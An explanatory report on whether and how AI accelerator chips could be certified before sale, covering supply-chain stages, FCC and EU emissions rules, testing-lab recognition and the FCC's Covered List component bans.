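# Pre-market conformity certification of AI accelerator hardware

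## What it means to certify an AI chip before sale

Under pre-market certification, nobody may sell a product until someone has shown that it meets set requirements. Many countries apply such rules to ordinary computers, mostly to prevent radio interference and electric shocks. It is an open question whether AI accelerators should have their own certification requirement. An AI accelerator is a chip, or a board carrying such chips, designed to do the matrix arithmetic of AI quickly, both in training (building a model from data) and in inference (running the finished model). Governments already treat these chips as strategic goods, and the United States restricts where they may go. A certification rule would instead apply to the hardware itself, whoever bought it.

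The first difficulty in certifying an AI accelerator is deciding what counts as the "product". An accelerator changes hands and form several times between the factory and the data centre, and the certificate has to apply to it at some stage in that process.

### From die to data centre

Most accelerators are designed by companies that own no chip factory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how the chips are then made. Designers such as NVIDIA and AMD send their circuit designs to a foundry, a contract chip factory. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Each copy is a die, a bare rectangle of silicon that cannot work until it is connected to power and memory.

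Companies trade in bare dies on a large scale. Tom's Hardware, in *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, quotes a letter from John Moolenaar, chair of the US House select committee on China. According to Moolenaar, the Chinese company Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to get millions of accelerator dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. US export rules now cover bare dies. Under a rule of November 2026, foundries and packaging firms must presume that any chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process is a controlled AI processor. To overcome the presumption, a designer needs documents certifying the chip's performance density or its total processing performance (TPP), the US measure that multiplies a chip's peak operation rate by the bit length of the operations. This check of documents is about as close as anyone comes to certifying a bare die. TSMC put several shipments on hold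 while it reviewed them, as Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

A packaging firm then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory and encloses them in one unit with electrical contacts. Most people picture this unit when they hear "chip". This is the earliest stage at which a laboratory could run the accelerator with its own memory.

Once a manufacturer fixes the package to a board, the certification requirements depend on who is buying the board. Under the US emissions rule, *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), a supplier needs no authorisation for a subassembly that it sells to an equipment manufacturer for further fabrication. The manufacturer must instead obtain authorisation for the finished machine. The corresponding EU law, *Directive 2014/30/EU* (2014), counts a component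 as a full "apparatus" if it is for the end-user to install. Neither text mentions accelerators, but together they seem to imply that the same board can be a part when a server maker buys it and a finished product when an end-user does. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, a network card that the company sells separately, carries its own US emissions marking.

A server holds several accelerators. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current model, holds eight, which NVIDIA calls GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original use. The regulatory marks on such a server cover the whole machine, and only in the configuration that the laboratory tested. NVIDIA's *Safety* guidance warns owners that fitting components other than the specified ones voids the approvals.

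When a customer buys a whole rack of GPUs, a regulator could reasonably count the rack as one product or each GPU as a separate product. Lenovo (2026) offers the GB300 NVL72 as a turnkey rack of 72 GPUs, four to a tray, linked to work as one large computer. NVIDIA's guide to a similar machine, the DGX GB200, defines the "system" as the entire rack.

Product law applies awkwardly to data centres, which are constructed rather than manufactured. The European Union directive does not mention them, but they seem to fit its category of "fixed installation", a combination of equipment assembled for permanent use at a predefined location. A fixed installation must meet the same basic requirements as a product but needs no declaration or mark, and the authorities step in when there are signs of trouble, such as complaints about interference. A manufacturer can also skip most of the ordinary procedure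 for equipment that it builds for one particular installation and does not otherwise sell.

That last exemption points to a gap in any rule that applies only at the point of sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design accelerators for their own services, and a chip that never leaves the company that designed it is never sold. To cover such chips, the rule would also have to apply at import or first use. The EU directive does cover first use, which it calls "putting into service".

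Few products would need certification, whether it took place at the die, package or server stage. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. The best stage depends on what is being certified. Radio emissions depend on the enclosure and the power supply, so measuring them on a die makes little sense. Computing speed can already be measured at the package stage. A hidden circuit would be in the die, and is much harder to look for once the server is assembled.

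### The chain of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, breaks it into steps that are much the same for toys and servers.

Certification starts with a written requirement. Carnahan and Phelps prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. They say a good water-pipe standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the maker free to choose the material. For an AI chip, "must report its location to within so many kilometres" would be a performance requirement, and "must contain this security circuit" would be a design requirement. The requirement also has to cover everything that matters to its purpose. If a safety standard for coffee pots deals only with the cord,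 a pot with a dangerous heating element can pass.

The next requirements are a test method, which is a set procedure for examining samples and reporting the data, and a laboratory to carry it out. The laboratory may be independent or belong to the manufacturer. Someone must then review the evidence and sign a statement that the product conforms, because a test report alone does not certify it. The statement is a supplier's declaration if the supplier issues it, and a certificate if it comes from a certification body, which is an organisation separate from the supplier. People often call both "certification", which hides the large difference between a supplier vouching for its own product and a separate organisation doing so.

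Carnahan and Phelps write that regulators generally accept a supplier's own assurance that a product meets requirements where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where there is a working way to remove bad products from the market. It is far from clear that AI chips qualify, because an accelerator that has gone to an undisclosed buyer abroad probably cannot be recovered.

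Certification shifts trust to the laboratory and the certification body, so someone has to check them too. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent to do its work.

The next step is the mark, a label that shows customs officers and buyers that someone has made the required statement. The EU's CE mark is the best known. The EU directive on electromagnetic interference lets the manufacturer either assess its own product or have an independent body do a type examination. The manufacturer must attach the mark before the first sale and keep the paperwork for ten years.

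The last step is surveillance. A laboratory tests samples, but the approval covers every later unit of the same type, so someone has to check that those units still match. Certification bodies may retest products taken from the marketplace. Public authorities run their own checks, known as market surveillance, and in the EU they can order a manufacturer to fix a product, withdraw it or recall it from users.

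### Five claims, and the marks on a present-day server

Whatever the procedure for issuing it, a certificate for an AI chip could mean several different things. It could mean that the chip does not interfere with radio signals or endanger its users, that it performs as declared, that it is secure and free of hidden functions, that it comes from an acceptable maker, or that it has certain control features. A chip could easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

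NVIDIA's *Compliance* page for the DGX B300 server shows what certification currently covers. It has entries for about seventeen markets, counting the EU as one, and nearly all of them concern interference, safety or materials. For the United States, NVIDIA states that the server meets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits for a Class A digital device, which is equipment meant for commercial settings rather than homes. FCC rules let suppliers of Class A equipment declare compliance themselves. For electrical safety in the US and Canada, the server carries the cTUVus mark of TÜV Rheinland, an outside testing company accredited in both countries. The CE mark indicates compliance with EU rules on interference, electrical safety, hazardous substances and energy. Britain's UKCA mark covers the same areas except energy. The page also lists marks from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and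 India.

The server needs no China Compulsory Certificate because its rated current is above six amperes. The exemption does not depend on how much the server can compute, even though it is built for some of the most demanding computing work.

The page has no entry for performance. Outside testing of performance does exist for one route, export to China. A US rule of January 2026 requires a third party in the United States to verify a chip's specifications before it is exported there, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Unlike a normal customer, the export authorities fear that the chip is faster than advertised, not slower.

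There is also no entry for security or hidden functions. The nearest thing is a notification to Russia's Federal Security Service, which NVIDIA mentions without explanation (such notifications normally concern encryption). According to the National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026), Section 5949 of a 2022 US defence act grew out of a fear of "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software". But the section names manufacturers, so nobody has to inspect a chip to apply it. Rules commonly substitute the maker's identity for inspection, presumably because it is far easier to find out who made a chip than what is in it.

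A manufacturer's identity can now determine whether a device can be sold in the US. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise some devices because of a single "logic-bearing" component, a category that includes integrated circuits, from a firm on its Covered List of equipment judged a national security risk. Mondaq's *FCC Tightens Equipment Rules* (2026) explains that the refusal applies if the FCC would have rejected the device had the listed firm made all of it. Within weeks, the FCC had barred two products over parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The US ban is not specific to AI, but China has a list of approved AI chips.

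Control features are the most novel of the five. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's controllers) that reports on or limits how the chip is used. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several such mechanisms. Location verification provides evidence of roughly where a chip is. Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. Another design would cap the number of chips an owner can link together.

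The DGX B300 page lists no hardware governance mechanisms, and much of the technology for them is immature. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms. Some, such as using cloud companies' billing records, are available now but are not features of a chip. On-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use.

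By early December 2026, leaders of the US Congress had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the US to run its own software, which can track where processors are. This requirement is part of the customer's contract and doesn't involve a certification body.

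### Certificates, licences and lists

Certification, which is easy to confuse with several of the measures above, applies to a type of product. Once the type has passed, the certificate does not restrict which units of it the supplier can sell or who can buy them.

An export licence covers the transfer of a particular item to a particular foreign recipient. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an example. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. One server can therefore need a licence while an identical one does not, and testing the servers could not show which one needs it.

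Procurement lists restrict a particular buyer. In February 2026, US procurement officials proposed a rule, implementing Section 5949, that would stop federal agencies from buying products with chips from three named Chinese manufacturers, among others. Private companies could still buy these products. Rules on users do not regulate the hardware. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever chips they used.

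These categories mix in practice. The January 2026 rule makes a laboratory test part of export licensing, and the FCC's component ban makes a list of manufacturers part of product authorisation.

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI-specific certification for all sales of accelerators. The DGX B300 page is decent but not conclusive evidence, since NVIDIA sells the server in many markets and would have good reason to list such a certificate if it needed one. An edition of the server's user guide is dated October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), so the page may not reflect the newest rules, and a recent requirement in European, Chinese or Indian product law could have gone largely unnoticed abroad.

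## How emissions rules authorise computers before sale

Computers already undergo a pre-market check in the United States because they all unintentionally emit radio waves. Digital circuits switch currents on and off in time with a clock, and a wire carrying a rapidly changing current acts as an aerial. The pulses have sharp edges, which spread the energy over many multiples of the clock rate, so even a slow machine can disturb receivers tuned to much higher frequencies. *A Historical Look Back*, an article in the magazine *In Compliance* that revisits an industry paper from 1977, describes the resulting interference as buzzing and popping on an AM radio or a herringbone pattern on a television screen.

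*Waves Of Interference* (Smith, 2025) recounts how Steven Dompier ran a sorting program on his Altair 8800, a 1970s home computer, and heard a nearby radio buzz along with it. He then worked out how to play a Beatles song through the radio by running the right program.

### The 1979 decision and the two classes

The FCC began addressing interference from computers soon after a bad experience with citizens band (CB) radio, a cheap two-way radio that became a craze in the 1970s. Smith cites a 1977 Associated Press story that blamed CB sets for 83% of the complaints the agency received about television interference. In 1978 the FCC was still considering a voluntary approach, but in September 1979 it chose a binding one. It applied Part 15 of its rules, which covers devices that people may operate without an individual radio licence, to computers for the first time. The commissioners wrote that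 computers might otherwise become as intolerable a problem as CB radio had been. They were more concerned about computers disrupting neighbours' reception than about interference within one household.

The new rules were hard on small companies. A maker needed a spectrum analyser, a suitable test site and often a lot of metal shielding. Atari shielded its 800 model heavily, including the cartridge slots. Writers at the magazine *Kilobaud* complained that the FCC would treat a machine with 8K of memory that could be upgraded to 16K as two different computers. Whether each configuration counts as a separate product is also a question for AI servers, which customers can order in many configurations.

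The rules still divide computers into two classes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines a Class A device as one the supplier markets for commercial, industrial or business settings, and a Class B device as one the supplier markets for the home, even if offices buy it too.

Class B has the stricter limits, although a quick look at the numbers can suggest otherwise. The FCC's *Radiated emission limits* (2019) has separate figures for four frequency bands. In the lowest band, from 30 to 88 megahertz, which took in the lower American television channels, a Class B device may produce a field of at most 100 microvolts per metre. The figure for Class A is 90. But the Class B limit applies 3 metres from the device and the Class A limit applies at 10 metres. Field strength falls roughly in proportion to distance, so the Class A limit is equivalent, at 3 metres, to about

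90 × (10 ÷ 3) = 300 microvolts per metre.

An office machine may therefore produce a field about three times as strong as a home computer's, a difference of roughly 10 decibels.

Interference depends on where a computer is used, which nobody knows before it is sold, but the FCC can see how the supplier advertises it. The code's examples of personal computers include machines that run on a battery or a 120-volt supply and that suppliers advertise to the general public and sell through shops or mail-order catalogues. A supplier can ask for an exception by showing that the computer's price or performance makes it unsuitable for homes.

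A device's marketing does not always predict where it will be used. A hobbyist, for example, can buy a second-hand server and run it in a flat. The FCC's rules provide two remedies. If a type of device repeatedly causes harmful interference, the FCC may move it to Class B whatever its intended use. Anyone operating a device must also switch it off when the FCC notifies them that it is causing harmful interference, and may not restart it until they have fixed the problem.

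A device's class affects only how much it may emit, so a supplier's inaccurate account of the intended use does limited damage. Both classes must meet a limit, and the two limits differ by a factor of about three. A rule that exempted a chip from all requirements because its maker advertised it for video games would depend far more on the advertising.

### The 1996 reform

Until 1996, a company needed the FCC's approval before it could sell a personal computer in the United States. According to *RFI changes proposed* (1995) by ARRL, the American amateur radio league, the company had to send the agency all its measurement data and a detailed description of the product, then wait for a decision.

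The FCC's *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedures for Digital Devices* (1996) removed the wait for approval before personal computers and their peripherals could be sold. From 19 August 1996, the manufacturer or importer could have a product tested, declare that it complied and start selling it. The FCC expected the change to save industry about $250 million a year in administrative costs, but did not break down this estimate in its summary of the decision. It also expected products to reach the market sooner and thought small manufacturers would benefit most.

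The emission limits stayed exactly where they were, and the reform kept several safeguards:

- An accredited laboratory had to make the measurements, though it could belong to the manufacturer.
- A named party inside the United States had to take responsibility for the declaration.
- That party had to keep the design drawings, the test data and photographs of the test set-up until two years after production ended.
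- If the FCC asked, the party had 14 days to hand over the data and 60 days to supply a sample for the agency's own laboratory.

So the FCC's own review now came after sale, if at all. ARRL accepted that the limits would not change but objected that the agency was giving up oversight that had kept interference within practicable bounds. The concern was fair, because an agency that stops reviewing every application may in practice check very few products, even if it can ask for any file.

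The second half of the reform dealt with computers that small shops assembled from parts. A shop that offers ten processor boards, ten power supplies and ten enclosures can build a thousand different computers, and testing each combination would cost more than most of them could earn in sales. The FCC therefore let manufacturers get the boards and power supplies authorised separately. A shop that used only authorised parts could then sell the finished computer without testing it, so twenty tests would replace a thousand in this example.

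Parts that pass emissions tests separately can still fail when combined, so the FCC made its test of processor boards deliberately strict. The laboratory installed the board in a typical enclosure, added the other parts needed for a complete computer, and removed the cover to expose the circuitry at the top and on at least two sides. With the cover off, the computer could exceed the normal limit by no more than 3 decibels, or about 41%. For a Class B machine, this allowed roughly 141 microvolts per metre in the 30 to 88 megahertz band. If the computer exceeded the normal limit with the cover off, the laboratory also had to test it with the cover on, and it had to meet the normal limit in that second test.

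The shop also had to leave the original labels on the parts and follow each manufacturer's installation instructions, including any about shielded cables. It had to issue its own declaration for the finished computer, with a list of the parts. If the computer still caused interference, the FCC could make the shop test or modify it.

These requirements did not apply to servers, which were Class A equipment and already had a lighter procedure called verification, in which the manufacturer checked its own product and needed no approval. The FCC was therefore stricter with cheap home computers than with large business machines, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent interference with a neighbour's television. A regime concerned with computing power would presumably be stricter with the large machines.

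### Declaration and certification today

The FCC has since merged verification and the 1996 declaration into a single procedure, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. The other route, certification, is generally required for devices that transmit a wireless signal on purpose, according to Keller and Heckman's *FCC Authorization of Digital Devices*. These include phones and Wi-Fi routers but not ordinary servers.

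| | Supplier's declaration | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Server, GPU board, monitor | Phone, router, wireless card |
| Who tests it | The supplier, or any laboratory it chooses | An accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises |
| Who decides that it passes | The supplier | A certification body |
| What the FCC receives before sale | Nothing | The application and the test data |

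The modern declaration is looser than the 1996 version in one respect. The FCC's April 2026 order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies*, notes that equipment on the declaration route does not have to be tested at an accredited laboratory that the agency recognises.

#### A GPU board

A company that wants to sell a GPU board for AI work must first find out whether the rules cover it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a digital device, in part, as one that uses digital techniques and generates more than 9,000 timing pulses a second, and a modern GPU generates billions. The current eCFR text keeps this definition, which also covers equipment that uses radio-frequency energy for computation, sorting, storage or retrieval, whatever the computation is for.

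The next step is to decide what kind of digital device the board is. It is probably a peripheral, because the code's definition includes any interchangeable circuit board that increases a computer's processing speed. The code's examples are older "turbo" cards and "enhancement" boards, and an AI accelerator does much the same job on a far larger scale. The separate "CPU board" category seems not to fit, because it excludes boards whose only microprocessor works under the control of another one elsewhere in the machine.

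If the company sells the board only to server manufacturers, it does not have to authorise the board, because they will authorise the finished machine. If it sells the board to end-users, it has to authorise the board itself and choose a class. A board for home computers has to meet the Class B limits, but one marketed only to data centres can meet the Class A limits, even if both carry the same chip.

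The board can't run alone, so a laboratory has to test it in a host computer. Technicians run software that keeps the board busy, then measure the field at the set distance across the frequency bands. They also measure the electrical noise that the equipment sends back into the power line, which has its own limits. If the results are within the limits, the company writes its declaration, names a responsible party in the United States and puts the required statement in the manual. It can then start selling the board without filing anything with the FCC, so the agency may not know that the board exists.

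#### An AI server

Suppose a manufacturer buys eight such boards and builds them into a server. The boards may have no authorisation, and the shortcut for computers assembled from approved parts was written for personal computers. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the complete server complies, with its processors, power supplies, fans and cables in place.

The server will almost certainly be Class A, as NVIDIA's DGX B300 is. The manual must carry a notice explaining that the limits provide reasonable protection in a commercial environment. *Information to the user* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out this notice. If the manufacturer adds a Wi-Fi module for remote management, that transmitter needs certification. Otherwise the manufacturer's own declaration is enough.

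Size may make AI hardware difficult to test. A rack of 72 GPUs is heavy and needs far more power than a normal test bench supplies. In 1996 the FCC allowed companies to explain in writing why a product's size, weight or power needs made it impractical to ship a sample to the agency's laboratory. Inspectors would then have to rely on the company's records or travel to the machine. Regulators of AI hardware would probably face the same choice often.

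No one in this process asks how fast the server computes, who will buy it or what model it will train. The Covered List does make the manufacturer's identity relevant to equipment authorisation, but the result of the emissions test does not depend on who will use the server.

### The European version

The European Union's directive on electromagnetic compatibility lets manufacturers assess their own products before attaching the CE mark, which achieves a similar result under a different legal structure. The similarity is partly deliberate, since the FCC gave alignment with other parts of the world as one reason for the 1996 reform.

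The directive requires that equipment not disturb radio and telecommunications devices so much that they cannot work as intended, but it sets no field strength limits. Technical committees set the numerical limits and test methods in documents called harmonised standards. A product that meets the relevant standard is presumed to meet the law. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that the product complies, and most prefer to follow the standard.

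This arrangement lets engineers revise a test without asking legislators to amend the directive. That would be a considerable advantage for AI chips, whose performance changes quickly. The drawback is that a committee, in which industry experts usually do much of the work, decides a good part of what the law means in practice.

European law also covers immunity, meaning a product's ability to keep working when other equipment disturbs it. Part 15 of the American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, instead requires whoever operates a device to accept the interference that reaches it. A server maker selling in both markets must therefore run an extra set of tests for Europe. The emissions tests overlap more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) let makers of digital devices use the international standard CISPR 22 instead of the American limits on noise conducted into the power line,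 and European standards for computers drew on the same document.

Components get much the same treatment as in the United States. The rules differ more for the data centre itself, which seems to count as a fixed installation and so needs no CE mark. Its builders must instead follow good engineering practice and the instructions for the equipment they install, and document what they did. Someone must keep those documents while the installation operates. If neighbours complain, the authorities can ask for evidence of compliance and begin an assessment. The servers inside normally still need their own CE marks.

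The EU can regulate a large assembly of computers at a known address without treating it as a mass-produced product. This works for interference because the authorities can use complaints to work out where to look. Nobody outside a data centre would notice in the same way that its chips were training a dangerous model.

### Who does the testing

The certification route depends on test laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies, and the FCC decides which of them to recognise. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal, FCC Says* (2025) reports a total of 706 recognised organisations.

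The FCC counted 39 certification bodies in its April 2026 order, 23 in the United States and the rest in seven partner countries. The agency used to process applications alongside them, until the FCC's *Report and Order* on certification procedures left every application to these private bodies. They must also test samples of products they have already approved. Laboratories must be reassessed at least every two years.

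When a technology is so new that the test methods are not yet mature, the certification body must consult FCC staff before granting a certificate. The staff review the results and may ask questions or demand a sample. The FCC keeps a public list of the technologies that need this extra step. A certification scheme for AI chips would probably have to begin with nearly everything on such a list.

Foreign laboratories take part through mutual recognition agreements, in which two governments promise to accept results from each other's testing organisations. Some agreements cover only test data, while others also cover product approvals. The FCC participates in eight, including agreements with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. These agreements spare manufacturers from repeating the same work in each country, but they require regulators to trust organisations they do not directly supervise.

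The FCC (2026) says that until 2015 it accepted testing only in the United States and in countries with such agreements. It then began accepting tests from laboratories elsewhere, provided that a recognised body accredited them. China has no agreement with the United States, but it has many electronics factories, and testing a product near the factory is convenient. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) reported the FCC's estimate at the time that about 75% of newly certified devices were tested in China. The agency's order of October 2026 gives a figure of 82.3% for the previous year.

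### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

The FCC points out that accreditation bodies do not consider national security. In May 2025 it stopped recognising laboratories and certification bodies in which a "prohibited entity" held 10% or more. The category includes foreign adversary governments and companies on several US government lists. By the end of April 2026 the agency had refused or withdrawn recognition of 23 laboratories under this rule.

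The Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC lost its FCC recognition on 13 November 2026. D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, reports that a subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS owned 85% of the venture and a Chinese state-owned company owned the other 15%. The laboratory argued that the state-owned company had no control because SGS appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC replied that the 15% stake was disqualifying because it exceeded the threshold. It will not accept measurements the laboratory made after 13 November.

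The case depended on ownership, not on the quality of the laboratory's measurements. A fixed threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it can exclude a competent laboratory as readily as a bad one. A few months earlier, the FCC had begun proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, which admitted copying data from one report to another. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026) reports that officials found 33 FCC identification numbers apparently based on identical test reports, some of them for different products. Accreditation had not prevented this, and it seems the certification bodies that reviewed the reports had not either.

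On 29 October 2026 the FCC went further and made location a criterion for recognition. According to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026), from 1 December 2028 the agency will recognise only laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies in the United States and in "reciprocal economies", meaning those with a mutual recognition agreement or a comparable trade agreement with the United States. A laboratory that takes its measurements in China will no longer qualify by having its headquarters in an approved country.

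The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* reports several reasons that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, gave for the ban. Laboratories see confidential product details, often months before release, so they could steal designs. They could also let insecure equipment into the country. The worry about theft would be much stronger for an AI accelerator, whose design is worth more to a rival than a webcam's. The worry about security is harder to assess. A radio emissions test does not check for security flaws, so a laboratory could pass an insecure device without doing anything wrong.

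The order does not affect existing approvals. *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that companies may keep importing and selling equipment that a Chinese laboratory properly tested before the deadline. It also lists Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Malaysia among the reciprocal economies. Some of the testing now done in Shenzhen may therefore move only a short distance, although the ownership rule would still apply to any laboratory that took it over.

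The reciprocal economies may not have enough testing capacity. About five in six devices are now tested outside them, according to the order. Only about 4% are tested in the United States. If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories in the reciprocal economies will have to do about six times their present work by the end of 2028. Legal 500 adds that some Chinese laboratories may choose not to renew their recognition in the meantime, so the shortage could start before the deadline.

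The order largely does not affect AI servers, because it governs testing for certification, and a server without a radio transmitter needs only a declaration. Its manufacturer could still have it tested in Shenzhen in 2029. The 82.3% figure presumably leaves out such servers too, since the FCC receives no file on them. The FCC is asking for comments on whether to require products on the declaration route to be tested in laboratories in reciprocal economies as well. LexBlog's *FCC Tightens Rules for Covered Entities Components, Adds Requirements on E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, from July, to tighten the declaration process.

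A certification scheme for AI accelerators would have far fewer products to test than emissions rules cover, so it could probably manage with a handful of laboratories. Its administrators would still have to decide which laboratories to trust with the designs. If each government trusted only laboratories in its own or allied countries, a company selling worldwide might have to submit the same chip to several of them, and each extra laboratory would be another place from which the design could leak.

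### Why emissions suit a test before sale

Radio emissions are unusually easy to regulate in this way because the laboratory measures electromagnetic field strength, which is very nearly what causes the harm. A stronger field at a neighbour's aerial means a worse television picture. The regulator can therefore set a numerical limit, and a manufacturer can find out in advance whether its product will pass.

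The measurement is also repeatable, so two competent laboratories that test the same machine in the same arrangement should get similar results, within a known margin of error. The FCC can tolerate a supplier's declaration because it can call in a sample and measure it again. Repeatability also limits what a dishonest laboratory can get away with. Anyone with the right equipment and one of the products could check the copied reports from Dongguan.

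An emissions limit can also stay the same for a long time. Computers have become much faster since 1979, but the field strength that disturbs a radio receiver does not depend on the speed of the machine producing the field. A limit on computing power has no similar fixed reference point, because what counts as a powerful chip changes every few years.

A computer's emissions depend slightly on what its owner runs. Dompier could play a tune on the Altair only because different instructions produced different signals. A laboratory can account for this by running the machine hard and recording the highest readings, since no program loaded later is likely to make it radiate much more. A similar test cannot establish how an AI accelerator will be used, because running the chip at full load measures its speed, which is the same whether the buyer later uses it to fold proteins or to design a weapon.

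## Approvals that depend on who made the chip

The FCC can regulate computers because they can interfere with radio. The Communications Act lets the agency regulate that potential for interference in the public interest (Congressional Research Service, 2023). It has used this power to require authorisation for almost all electronic products before anyone imports or markets them. A refusal for any reason therefore keeps a product out of the American market. Since 2022 the FCC has refused some products because of who made them, even if they would pass every emissions test.

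### From interference to national security

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, requires the FCC to publish the Covered List. The agency adds equipment or services only when Congress, the Commerce Department or a national security body determines that they pose an unacceptable risk. According to Mondaq, the FCC has no discretion once it receives such a determination.

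The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the 22 July order that extended the ban to components, includes a history of these rules. In June 2021 the agency proposed to stop authorising equipment on the list. That November, while the proposal was pending, Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which directed the FCC to adopt the ban. The FCC adopted it in November 2022.

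The 2022 order relies on written statements from applicants and does not require anyone to open the device and look for security flaws. Anyone applying for certification must state in writing that the equipment is not on the list, and whether the applicant is a listed company. A listed company may not use a supplier's declaration for any of its equipment, even products the ban does not cover, and must go to a certification body instead. The FCC can revoke an authorisation quickly if the applicant's statement was false.

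The FCC can take months to decide whether a company counts as listed. In January 2026 it concluded that Luminys Systems was not on the list (FCC, 2026), about eleven months after the company first answered an order to explain itself. In the meantime, the agency's laboratory division had set aside the company's authorisations.

The 2022 ban left older models on sale. In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for stopping their import and marketing. It also barred devices containing a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit that manufacturers build into other products. The FCC first used the procedure in a notice of 26 June 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026), which covers equipment added to the list by the end of 2024. People who already own the equipment may keep using it.

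#### Whole classes of foreign-made goods

Until December 2025 the list named companies. Since then the FCC has added four classes of foreign-made products: drones and their critical components on 22 December 2025, routers on 23 March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots on 28 July 2026. A new foreign-made model in one of these classes cannot get authorisation, even if its maker is a trusted company in an allied country.

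A manufacturer can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a particular device or group of devices. According to Mondaq, the manufacturer has to disclose its foreign owners and supply chain in the application, and include a plan for moving production to the United States. The plan has little to do with whether the device is safe today, and requiring it makes the approval partly a tool of industrial policy.

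These classes are also hard to define. The July entry for inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current, lasted about three weeks before the FCC (2026) narrowed it. The new entry covers only inverters that work in parallel with the electricity grid and can communicate remotely. An inverter does not count as foreign-produced if it qualifies for a certain manufacturing tax credit, or if its maker builds it in the United States with enough domestic parts (currently more than 65% of the cost of all its components).

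As of November 2026 there was no such entry for AI accelerators. Adding one would be drastic, since TSMC makes most of the leading designs in Taiwan, and nearly every new model might then need a conditional approval.

### The component order

The FCC's order of 22 July 2026 closed what the agency called a loophole, which had let manufacturers put Huawei chips in their own routers even though Huawei routers could not be authorised.

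The order applies to any "logic-bearing hardware component". The FCC took nearly all of this term's definition from its emissions rules for digital devices, including the use of digital techniques and the threshold of 9,000 timing pulses a second. The definition covers modules, integrated circuits and other physical components, and also includes components that transmit intentionally.

Every modern AI accelerator therefore qualifies, as does almost any other digital chip, probably including the one that manages a laptop's battery. The FCC's examples of parts that do not qualify are housings, simple resistors, plain battery cells and motors without digital controllers.

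#### The test

The FCC refuses to authorise a device containing a listed company's component if its rules would bar the same device made entirely by that company. Such a component does not automatically disqualify a device.

The FCC would refuse a router from Huawei, so it also refuses any router with a Huawei chip, whoever made the rest of it. If the list names only a company's services, as it does for China Mobile's international telecommunications business, the rule has no effect on hardware. The rule covers a company's chips only if the list names the company, or if the company is a subsidiary or affiliate of one the list names. Making routers or robots abroad does not by itself bring a company's chips under the rule.

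The FCC reasons that a chip runs beneath the software meant to protect the device, so a listed company could hide a function in it that antivirus programs and firewalls would generally not detect. Unlike most software flaws, such a function might also be impossible to patch. The argument is mostly about what a listed company could do. The agency wrote that one "could potentially introduce" malicious logic, and the rule applies even if nobody has found any. This is reasonable if inspection can't reliably detect such logic, but the argument is much weaker if it can.

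The ban applies only to new authorisations. It took effect on 13 October 2026 and exempted applications already in progress. The FCC rejected a long transition because manufacturers might have used it to flood the market with suspect devices.

#### The legal authority

The Secure Equipment Act required the FCC to refuse approval for equipment on the Covered List, but a device that an unlisted company makes with one listed part is not itself on the list. The FCC described its rule as generally consistent with that act and relied on the Communications Act for independent authority.

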